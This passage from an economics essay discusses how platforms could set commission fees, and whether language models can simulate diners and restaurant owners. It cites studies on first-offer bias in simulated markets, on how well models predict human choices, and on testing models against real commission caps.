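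Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the training includes a strong enough penalty on extreme policies. Unlike a follower model, this approach doesn't require the platform to know why sellers react as they do. However, each round is a live deployment, so a platform that sets fees monthly gets at most twelve rounds a year, and fewer if sellers need several months to adjust. The Stackelberg POMDP is meant to find the optimal policy, not just a stable one, but it needs a simulated response procedure, so the platform again has to check whether the simulated followers are realistic.

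### Language models as buyers and sellers

Researchers have begun to use language models to simulate the followers. A modeller can describe a new fee rule to a language model playing a restaurant owner and ask whether the owner would stay, without first using past data to estimate how owners respond to fees. This seems to avoid the Lucas critique, provided the model answers as owners would.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which language models act for customers and for businesses, including restaurants. All the models tested had a strong bias towards the first offer they received, which made a seller's speed of reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as its quality. Diners choosing from a list of restaurants may also favour the top, but probably not by that much. Because the models were acting as assistants, the result is better evidence about markets where people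 delegate their shopping to AI than about how people shop for themselves.

Other studies test how closely language models match human behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the specialised models psychologists had built for the individual experiments. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate particular individuals by giving language models each person's answers to a long survey. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between a person's responses and those of their "digital twin" averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's.

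Too little variation among diners would be a particular problem for a platform. A slightly higher fee loses a few diners when they differ widely, but nearly identical diners all stay until the fee reaches some level and then leave together, like the two buyers in the market solved by hand. A platform trained on nearly identical diners would raise its fee to just below that level, and in a real market it would lose many of its members before the fee got that high.

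The commission caps could also be used to test language models. Researchers could give the models the roles of diners and restaurant owners, impose a 15 percent cap and compare the changes in orders and listings with the measured ones. But the models may have been trained on the studies that reported those changes, and could repeat the results without being able to predict them. New York's looser cap is a fairer test for models whose training data ended before anyone had measured its effects.
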